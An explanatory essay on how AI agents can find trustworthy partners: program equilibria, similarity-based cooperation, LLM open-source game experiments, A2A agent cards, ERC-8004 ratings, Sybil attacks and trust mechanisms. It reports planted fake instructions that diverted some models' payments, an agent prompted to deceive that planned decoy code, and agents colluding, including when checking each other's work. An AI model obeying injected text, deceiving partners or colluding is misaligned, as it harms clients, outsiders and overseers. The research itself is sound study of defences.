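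Simulating a partner beforehand works only if the partner can't tell the simulation from the real encounter. In the model it can't, because the program receives the same input in both cases. A real agent might notice that it is being tested and cooperate only during the test.

Programs that use proofs can also cooperate with programs that use simulation. Oesterheld explained to Filan how this works when the proof-based program looks for a proof that its own cooperation would lead its partner to cooperate. The proof is easy to find because the simulating program copies whatever its partner does in the simulation. Two owners' programs can therefore cooperate even if they use different methods and the owners haven't agreed on anything.

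The simulating program also cooperates with a partner that always cooperates, although it could exploit that partner without consequences. Filan considers this a drawback. Oesterheld is less sure, because an apparently unconditional cooperator may be part of a strategy that rewards agents for treating it well. In a population, the main concern is that unconditional cooperators could spread and let defectors back in, as happened in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations.

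The original program reacts only to a single simulated move, which limits the agreements it can enforce. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) presents programs that can enforce many more agreements. The paper also proves that simulation can't achieve everything Tennenholtz's method can unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

### Cooperating with similar agents

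Agents may not need to see each other's code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each agent observes only one number, possibly noisy, that measures how differently the two agents make the decision at hand.

In the simplest example, each owner chooses a threshold for their agent. Each agent observes the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. It cooperates if this sum is no greater than its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate.

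Suppose one owner lowers its threshold to 0.9 in order to defect a little more. The gap is now 0.1, so its agent cooperates only if the random number is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time. The other agent sees the gap too and cooperates 90% of the time. With b = 3 and c = 1, the first owner now earns 0.9 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.9, which is less than the 2 it had before. In general, lowering the threshold by d saves 2dc in helping costs but loses db in help received, so cooperation is an equilibrium if

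b ≥ 2c

This condition is stricter than b > c, because the agent that changes its threshold reduces its own cooperation twice as much as its partner's. Both agents can also get stuck at a lower common threshold. For example, if both choose 0.5, they cooperate half the time, and neither owner gains by changing only their own agent's threshold.

Similarity helps rule out unfair deals. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that in symmetric games like this one, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if the measure of difference between them treats them alike, is lowest for exact copies and meets one further technical condition.

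They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. The networks played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which a move is a complicated function, and a network cooperates more the closer its output is to a target function. Each network scores −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. Each received a noisy measure of the difference between the two networks' outputs, and they took turns learning to score higher against each other.

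In 26 runs without advance training, the networks generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of about −5.3. In another 28 runs, the experimenters first trained each network to do well against an exact copy of itself and against random networks. The networks reached a partly cooperative equilibrium in 26 of these runs. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, slightly more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation.

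The preparation was necessary because an agent benefits from cooperating with similar agents only if its partner already does the same. Even prepared networks became less cooperative when they trained against each other. Agents from different developers would have to learn separately to cooperate with similar agents before they met. If one developer skipped this training, the other developer's agent would gain nothing by cooperating.

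### Language models that read and write programs

Language models make these ideas easier to try because they can read and write code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave twelve models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the experimenters removed comments and informative class names, and 84% after they also replaced the remaining names with random strings.

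That accuracy may not be enough to screen strangers. If 90 of 100 programs cooperate and a model judges both kinds with 88% accuracy, it will reject about 9 of the 10 defectors but also about 11 cooperators. The models were also less accurate on programs that make random choices, as Oesterheld's simulating program does. And the test covered only ten rounds with a cooperator, so a program that first defects in round 11 would pass.

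Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players collect coins on a grid. They prompted agents to maximize their score, to do so cooperatively, or to do so with deception where useful. Over ten rounds of rewriting, each agent could study its opponent's previous program, and its own program could read the opponent's current code during play.

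In a simulation where successful types spread, the plain score maximizers took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. Programs examined their opponents' code much less after the first round, and in the prisoner's dilemma they moved towards simple versions of Tit-for-Tat. Much of the cooperation there may therefore have come from repeated play, with open code contributing little.

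The same doubt applies to another of their tests, in which DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar ones. The programs in each pair were written in response to separate requests, and they cooperated in 85.5% of moves over ten 20-round games. Programs that cooperated only with exact copies of themselves would have done far worse, since the texts differed. But the prompt also recommended cooperating in the first round and falling back on Tit-for-Tat when unsure.

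The prompt suggested looking for certain words in the opponent's code. This is risky because an agent that checks for words without working out what the code does is relying on a tag, which a defector can also carry. Oesterheld told Filan about an early programming tournament in which many programs searched for particular words. He thought that the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

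### Models told that they face themselves

Two agents running on the same model may not need to inspect each other's code, because exact copies with the same input and no randomness make the same choice. Philosophers disagree about whether this gives an agent a reason to cooperate, since its own choice doesn't cause its copy's. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues avoid the dispute by analysing the agents' owners, who choose policies knowing how the agents will respond to similarity.

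*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) tested how models react to being told, by name, that they are playing against themselves. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 played a repeated public goods game. Being told this changed average contributions by at most 4 points, up or down depending on the prompt. Apart from Llama 4, models told to pursue the common good tended to defect more when they believed they faced themselves, while models told to pursue their own gain tended to cooperate more.

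So a shared name doesn't reliably lead agents to cooperate. It is also weak evidence that they are similar, because two agents can run on the same model with opposite instructions. Zhu and colleagues' reasoning agents never helped each other in the donation game without gossip, even when they all ran on the same model.

### Checking a real agent

Most language-model agents have no short program for a partner to read. Their decisions come from a neural network, whose weights the developer often keeps private, together with a prompt, a memory and other tools. Publishing the weights would not solve the problem because, as Cooper and colleagues note, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large network. Simulation works even when nobody understands the network, but the partner needs a working copy of the whole agent and enough computing power to run it.

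An owner could instead let a short, readable program make the decision, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did. Cooper and colleagues also suggest treating prompts as programs that a language model interprets. Two owners who use the same model could then exchange prompts, but they would still have to predict how the model will follow them.

The agent must also run the code it shows. In Tennenholtz's model, it always does, because one computer reads both programs and runs them. On an open network, an owner could publish a cooperative program and run a different one. The published code would then be another label that a defector can copy.

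A trusted platform could run both programs, or the owner's machine could provide attestation, in which secure hardware signs a fingerprint of the program it has loaded. The partner compares this with the fingerprint of the code it has read. It then has to trust the hardware instead of the owner. A match also reveals little if the program gets its decisions from a remote model, since that model can change while the program stays the same. The experiments with language models didn't test attestation, because the experimenters ran all the code themselves.

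Showing code can also help an opponent. Oesterheld gives the example of trading bots, which owners keep secret because one trader's gain is usually another's loss. In the coin game, an agent told to deceive saw that its opponent's previous program always followed the same greedy rule. It wrote a program that predicted the opponent's next step and chose the best reply. It also planned to hide this from readers with a decoy function and misleading comments, but the final program contained neither. Across the experiment, the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

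Owners could reveal less by letting a mediator read both programs in private and report only how similar they are. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues propose such a mediator as one possible source of their similarity signal. However, less information may mean less cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only partial information about each other in a prisoner's dilemma, and found that greater transparency increased both the cooperation possible in equilibrium and the cooperation that emerged under replicator dynamics. They regard this as a danger when developers have AI agents check one another's work, because agents that can verify each other's intentions may also collude more easily.

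## Directories, identities and false ratings in open agent networks

Agents that sell services to strangers rarely show their code. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a widely supported standard for communication between agents with different owners, assumes that a client does not see the model, memory or tools of the agent it hires, so the client has to rely on descriptions, identities and ratings.

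Suppose a company's purchasing agent needs a contract translated and has no regular supplier. It has to find candidates, check that they are who they claim to be and choose one. Afterwards it can report how the job went. At each step it may learn about a supplier's competence, such as whether the supplier can translate legal text, or about its conduct, such as whether it does the work once paid. Cooperative agents need information about conduct to find each other, but present systems supply much less of it than information about competence.

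### Finding candidates

Google released A2A in April 2025. Version 1.0 became final in March 2026, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August, according to the foundation's guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026).

Under A2A, a supplier publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed address on its website. The card gives the agent's name and skills, where to reach it and how to log in. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* compares this file to a business card. Each skill consists of a name, some tags and some examples, so the purchasing agent has to work out whether "legal documents" covers its contract. The supplier writes the card, and nothing on it shows how the agent treated earlier clients.

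The purchasing agent also needs to know which websites to look at. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a working document for internet engineers, surveys the available methods, including fixed addresses, directory services and extensions to the internet's domain name system, but does not recommend one. A2A has no standard registry, so anyone who needs a searchable index has to build or buy one.

Public agent cards were still rare in mid-2026. Lane (*Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, 2026) checked 22,341 web hosts from a catalogue of companies that offer APIs. Sixty-five providers had a card, and 15 of them kept it at an outdated address where current clients don't look. Lane counted only 10 cards that fully followed the format. That number may be too low, because Lane treated the field "supportedInterfaces" as an error, while Ghumare describes it as standard in version 1.0. The survey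 also missed agents on private networks.

Lane's catalogue now grades every card it finds. A good grade means the owner has published a valid file, which a fraudulent supplier can do as easily as an honest one.

### Checking who a supplier is

An attacker can forge a card. In one attack Ghumare describes, the false card copies a trusted one and changes only the address where clients send their work. Digital signatures guard against this because, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), they let a client confirm that a card came from the domain it names. The client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind that domain, because a dishonest supplier can sign its own card and, after cheating a client, register a new domain and sign another.

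*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more informative identity for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Each instance would have an ID, and parties considering an interaction with it could look up information linked to that ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) develops the proposal for agents. An ID could present an agent's certificates, help trace an incident to the agent that caused it, and connect the actions of sub-agents to the agent that created them. Ordinary login tokens can't do this because they don't link an agent's activity with one client to its activity with another. However, attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

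*ERC-8004*, a blockchain proposal, puts part of this idea into practice. Its proposers present it as an extension of A2A that helps agents choose partners in other organisations without prior trust. It has an Identity Registry, which gives each agent a number and a link to its description, a Reputation Registry for clients' ratings, and a Validation Registry for independent checks of an agent's work. The first two have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) still calls ERC-8004 a proposed standard and counts more than 550,000 agent identities registered on blockchain markets by October.

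Most of these identities probably don't belong to working agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined about 173,000 registrations made on three blockchains by 13 May. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description and at least one working service address. Many of the rest were placeholders that owners had created in bulk.

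An ERC-8004 identity is also a token that its owner can sell. Ratings are attached to the identity's number, so a buyer acquires a record of how somebody else's agent behaved.

| Source of information | What it contains | Competence or conduct | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent card | The owner's description of an agent's skills | Claimed competence | Version 1.0 final since March |
| Card catalogue | Collected cards, sometimes graded for format | Claimed competence | Several catalogues, no standard one |
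| ERC-8004 Identity Registry | A number and a link to a description | Claimed competence | Running, though the standard is a proposal |
| ERC-8004 Reputation Registry | Scores with labels that the rater chooses, such as uptime or success rate | Mostly competence in these examples, but raters could report conduct | Running |
| ERC-8004 Validation Registry | Independent checks of work | Mainly competence | Not on the three main networks by mid-May |
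| Agent ID | Links to certificates and incidents | Potentially both | Proposal |

### Choosing among offers

Once the purchasing agent has a list of candidates, it has to contact some and compare their offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language-model agents do this in a simulated market built by Microsoft researchers. Each customer has an assistant agent, and each business has a service agent. The larger of the market's two versions had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

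A typical customer wanted one to three dishes from a restaurant with one or two particular features, such as outdoor seating. The assistant could search the listings, exchange messages with restaurants, receive offers and pay. A purchase succeeded only if it met every requirement, and the customer then gained the value of the meal minus its price. If the purchase was wrong, the customer lost the whole price. The researchers also ran a version with building contractors.

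The assistants were much better at dealing with suitable businesses than at finding them. When given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. Results were worse with an ordinary keyword search, but the leading commercial models still did better than buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

Customers gained less when searches returned more results. In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of results from 3 to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

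They also strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, which won between 60% and 100% of the time across models. In most cases, the third almost never won. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though it was smaller in at least one case. GPT-4.1 took the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that this habit is part of the reason longer lists led to worse results, because early offers come from unsuitable businesses more often when the list is longer.

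The bias would also help exploiters. If one of three suppliers is an exploiter, it gets a third of the business when clients choose at random, but if it always answers first, it gets 60% even from a client with the smallest bias in the experiment. An easy remedy would be for clients to wait for several offers before choosing, which a marketplace could enforce by releasing all offers at once.

In another test, some businesses put false or manipulative text in their descriptions. They invented awards, made up satisfied customers, warned of food poisoning at competitors, or included text posing as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to a business that used false instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tricks, but restaurants using the strongest false instructions received an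 average of 1.6 payments out of 3. Agent cards can be manipulated in the same way, since a client's model reads the descriptions on them. Ghumare advises treating every card as untrusted input.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about newer ones. The market also had no ratings or repeat business, and businesses could not take payment and then deliver poor work. The experiment therefore tested whether agents can find a competent and suitable supplier, but not whether they can find an honest one.

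### When a new name pays

After the job, the purchasing agent can post a report for later clients. A simple way to turn such reports into a score is the beta rating. For an agent with g good and d bad reports, it is

(g + 1)/(g + d + 2)

This is the share of good reports after adding one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one. The imaginary reports keep a single real report from producing a score of 0 or 1, and they matter less as real reports accumulate. When 9 out of 10 reports are good, the score is 0.83. When 90 out of 100 are good, it is 0.89, closer to the actual share of 0.9.

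An agent with 2 good and 8 bad reports scores 3/12, or 0.25, while a newcomer with no reports scores 1/2, or 0.5. The agent can therefore double its score by dropping its name and registering again, which is called whitewashing. Under this formula, a new name improves the score of any agent with more bad reports than good ones.

A system can discourage this by giving newcomers a lower score. If it adds one imaginary good report and nine imaginary bad ones, the rating becomes (g + 1)/(g + d + 10). A newcomer then starts at 0.1, while the agent with 2 good and 8 bad reports has 0.15, so that agent is better off keeping its name. In general, a new name raises an agent's score only if its share of good reports is below a newcomer's starting score. But honest newcomers also start at 0.1, and they need 8 good reports in a row to reach 0.5, where they would otherwise have started.

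Whitewashing is easier where an agent can move between systems. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a forum proposal, notes that ERC-8004 has no way of linking an agent's identities on different blockchains. TAP would let owners link them, and penalties would stay with the agent even if its owner later removed a link. An owner could still escape these penalties by never linking an identity it intends to misuse. Clients could guard against this by refusing to deal with unlinked identities, but they would then be distrusting newcomers again.

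### What distrust costs honest newcomers

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999; journal version 2001), Friedman and Resnick worked out how much of this distrust is unavoidable. In their model, agents from a large population meet at random and play a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. They can see the full history of each other's current names. In every round, a fraction α of the agents leaves and as many new ones arrive.

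If agents can't change names, they can cooperate with everyone except those that broke the rules in the previous round, and almost everyone cooperates. But if agents can change names freely, one can defect and come back in the next round as a newcomer.

Friedman and Resnick's solution is to put newcomers at a disadvantage, which is known as paying dues. When a newcomer meets an established agent with a clean record, the newcomer cooperates and the established agent sometimes defects. If it defects, the newcomer gets −1 and the established agent gets 2, instead of the 1 each would get if both cooperated. An agent that changes its name becomes a newcomer and faces this disadvantage again.

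Suppose α = 0.1, so an agent stays for ten rounds on average. Defecting on a cooperator gains it 1 immediately. The agent has a 90% chance of still being there in the next round, so to deter defection, starting again must reduce its payoff by at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Established agents impose this loss by defecting on about 58% of the newcomers they meet. A newcomer therefore loses about 1.05 in its first round, and an agent that gives up its old name also loses 0.06 in dues it would have collected from others.

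Honest agents recover only part of their dues by collecting from later newcomers, because each defection takes 2 from the newcomer and gives only 1 to the established agent. The average loss is α/(2 − α) of the payoff from full cooperation, or about 5% when agents stay for ten rounds and 14% when they stay for four. An agent that leaves early loses more than average because it has little time to collect.

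Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where agents occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does noticeably better than requiring dues from newcomers. Distrusting newcomers only after somebody has misbehaved would help little, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round and newcomers would nearly always face distrust. A hazing period with mutual defection is more wasteful than dues, because nobody receives what the newcomer gives up.

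An entry fee avoids this waste because someone receives the money. But owners value money differently. Suppose one dollar matters as much to a poor owner as 100 dollars do to a rich one. With α = 0.1, a fee must exceed 111 dollars to stop the rich owner's agent from defecting and registering again. The poor owner's agent can earn at most the equivalent of 10 dollars during its stay, so it won't join at that price, and any fee low enough for it to join would not deter the rich owner's agent.

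The remaining solution is to limit the supply of names. Friedman and Resnick suggest an intermediary that issues each person only one pseudonym for a given marketplace. A method called blind signing lets the intermediary confirm that a person has not already had a pseudonym, without learning which pseudonym it is approving. Agents with such names can trust each other from the start, because nobody can return under a different name. For software agents, the limit would have to apply to owners, because an owner can copy its software as often as it likes. The intermediary would therefore need a reliable way to tell owners apart, and a company might still obtain several names by setting up subsidiaries.

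### Reviews from invented clients

An owner can also use new names to write its own reviews. In a Sybil attack, which the computer scientist John Douceur described in 2002, one party runs many identities to distort a system that counts identities. ALIGN's agents coped with two colluders, but a single owner on an open network might run thousands.

ERC-8004 stops an agent's registered owner from rating it, but the owner can rate it from another account. According to Xiong and colleagues, the median fee for posting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. If a marketplace used the beta rating, 20 fake good reports would raise the agent with 2 good and 8 bad reports from 0.25 to 0.72. Posting those 20 reports would cost about $1.10 on Ethereum and 5 cents on Base. In the current registry, one top score is enough to lift a typical rated agent above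 a threshold of 90.

The same study looked for reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from a common source. It flagged these shares as part of coordinated campaigns:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no reviews after removing them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A platform might fund accounts for many independent users, so a common source of money doesn't prove fraud. But the purchasing agent can't distinguish fraud from platform funding using the ratings, more than 98% of which included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Requiring proof of payment would make fake reviews somewhat more expensive, although an owner that pays itself loses only the transaction fee.

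### Scores that start from trusted agents

Better formulas can't solve the problem if they treat all identities alike. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) studied symmetric reputation functions, whose scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the agents are. Every such system is theoretically open to Sybil attacks, according to Traupman's summary of their result.

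An attacker can match the top agent's score under a symmetric reputation function by copying the pattern of ratings. Suppose a network has 1,000 agents and one of them has the highest score. The attacker creates 1,000 identities and has them rate each other exactly as the real agents do. One of the fakes now has the same position in the copy as the top agent has in the original, so the function has to give both the same score.

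A function can avoid this by measuring reputation from a particular starting point. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* notes that Cheng and Friedman found some such functions to be Sybil-proof. The purchasing agent could start from itself and count only supplier ratings that come through agents it already trusts. But a newcomer doesn't yet trust any agents, so many systems begin with a few that everyone is supposed to trust.

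EigenTrust, a well-known method for file-sharing networks, works like this. Each agent divides its trust among the agents that have served it well, and an agent's score depends on the scores of those that trust it:

score of j = (1 − a) × Σ (score of i × share of i's trust given to j) + a × pⱼ

The sum runs over all agents i. The weight a determines how much of the total score comes directly from the trusted starting agents, and pⱼ is positive only for them.

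Suppose a = 0.2, and an attacker's identities trust only each other. If the rest of the network gives them a total trust of x, their combined score S satisfies S = 0.8(S + x), so S = 4x. This holds whether the attacker has 10 identities or 10,000. If nobody else trusts them, their combined score is zero. If other agents direct 1% of their trust to them, they end up with just under 4% of the total score. To gain more, the attacker has to deceive real agents or become one of the trusted ones.

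Zhang and colleagues use a similar idea to limit how much money agents can lose. In AgentValve, each agent sets an amount of trust for others, and a payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller. Suppose two honest agents each extend 10 dollars of trust to an attacker's group. The group can create any number of identities and extend thousands of dollars of trust among them, but honest buyers together can never have more than 20 dollars at risk with the group at one time. A good report frees the trust used for a payment so it can support another, while a bad report uses it up permanently.

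An attacker could pose as a buyer and file false bad reports to use up the trust between honest agents. AgentValve makes the attacker pay honest sellers first and limits the length of trust chains. With chains of at most four links, the attacker can destroy no more than three dollars of trust for every dollar it has paid to honest agents.

In tests of AgentValve with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit, and approving a typical payment cost between 4 and 21 cents. The tests used past Ethereum transactions and simulated payments, so they didn't show whether real agents would extend trust sensibly. AgentValve assumes that its starting agents are honest, and a new supplier has to pay one of them to receive its first trust. Whoever chooses the starting agents therefore has power over who can enter the market.

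### Honest agents that nobody chooses

Good agents can lose access to partners even when ratings are honest. Suppose clients refuse every supplier with a beta rating below 0.5, and an honest supplier receives a bad report on 5% of its jobs because of mistakes or misunderstandings. Its rating falls below 0.5 as soon as its bad reports outnumber its good ones. The chance that this ever happens is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, and nearly all of that risk is in its first job. Afterwards nobody hires it, so it can't earn the good reports that would correct its record. A competitor could do the same to a newcomer by posting one false report, for a few cents in ERC-8004 fees.

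The cutoff of 0.5 is stricter than the payoffs require. In a single donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, cooperating with an agent is better than refusing to play if the agent cooperates with probability above 1/3. If clients refuse only suppliers rated below 1/3, one bad report at the start does not exclude an honest supplier, and its risk of permanent exclusion drops to about 0.25%. A constant defector can also exploit a second client under each name, so the lower cutoff does little harm only where new names are hard to obtain.

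Marketplaces could also give rejected agents occasional small jobs, which would produce new evidence about them while limiting the possible loss. Individual clients have little reason to offer these jobs, because each would take the risk while all later clients benefit from the report.

### Partners who cooperate against others

Good matching can also harm those outside the partnership. Sellers who agree to keep prices high face a social dilemma in which cooperators keep to the agreement and defectors offer customers lower prices. Records of past behaviour, the threat of losing partners and checks on each other's code can all help such a group stay together.

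Suppose each act of help in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 also takes 4 from outsiders. Each act then lowers the combined payoff of helper, recipient and outsiders by 2, so a design that raises cooperation from 10% to 90% makes the total loss nine times as large. Bansal and colleagues mention earlier studies in which pairs of agents colluded, so cooperation that harms outsiders is a practical concern for language-model agents too.

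Ratings from partners can't reveal harm to outsiders. Members of a cartel would rate each other highly, and a matchmaker that relied on those ratings would keep pairing them. An operator therefore also needs reports from the people affected, such as customers. Some tasks may also require keeping certain agents apart. For example, competing bidders in an auction should not be able to choose one another as partners, however well they cooperate.
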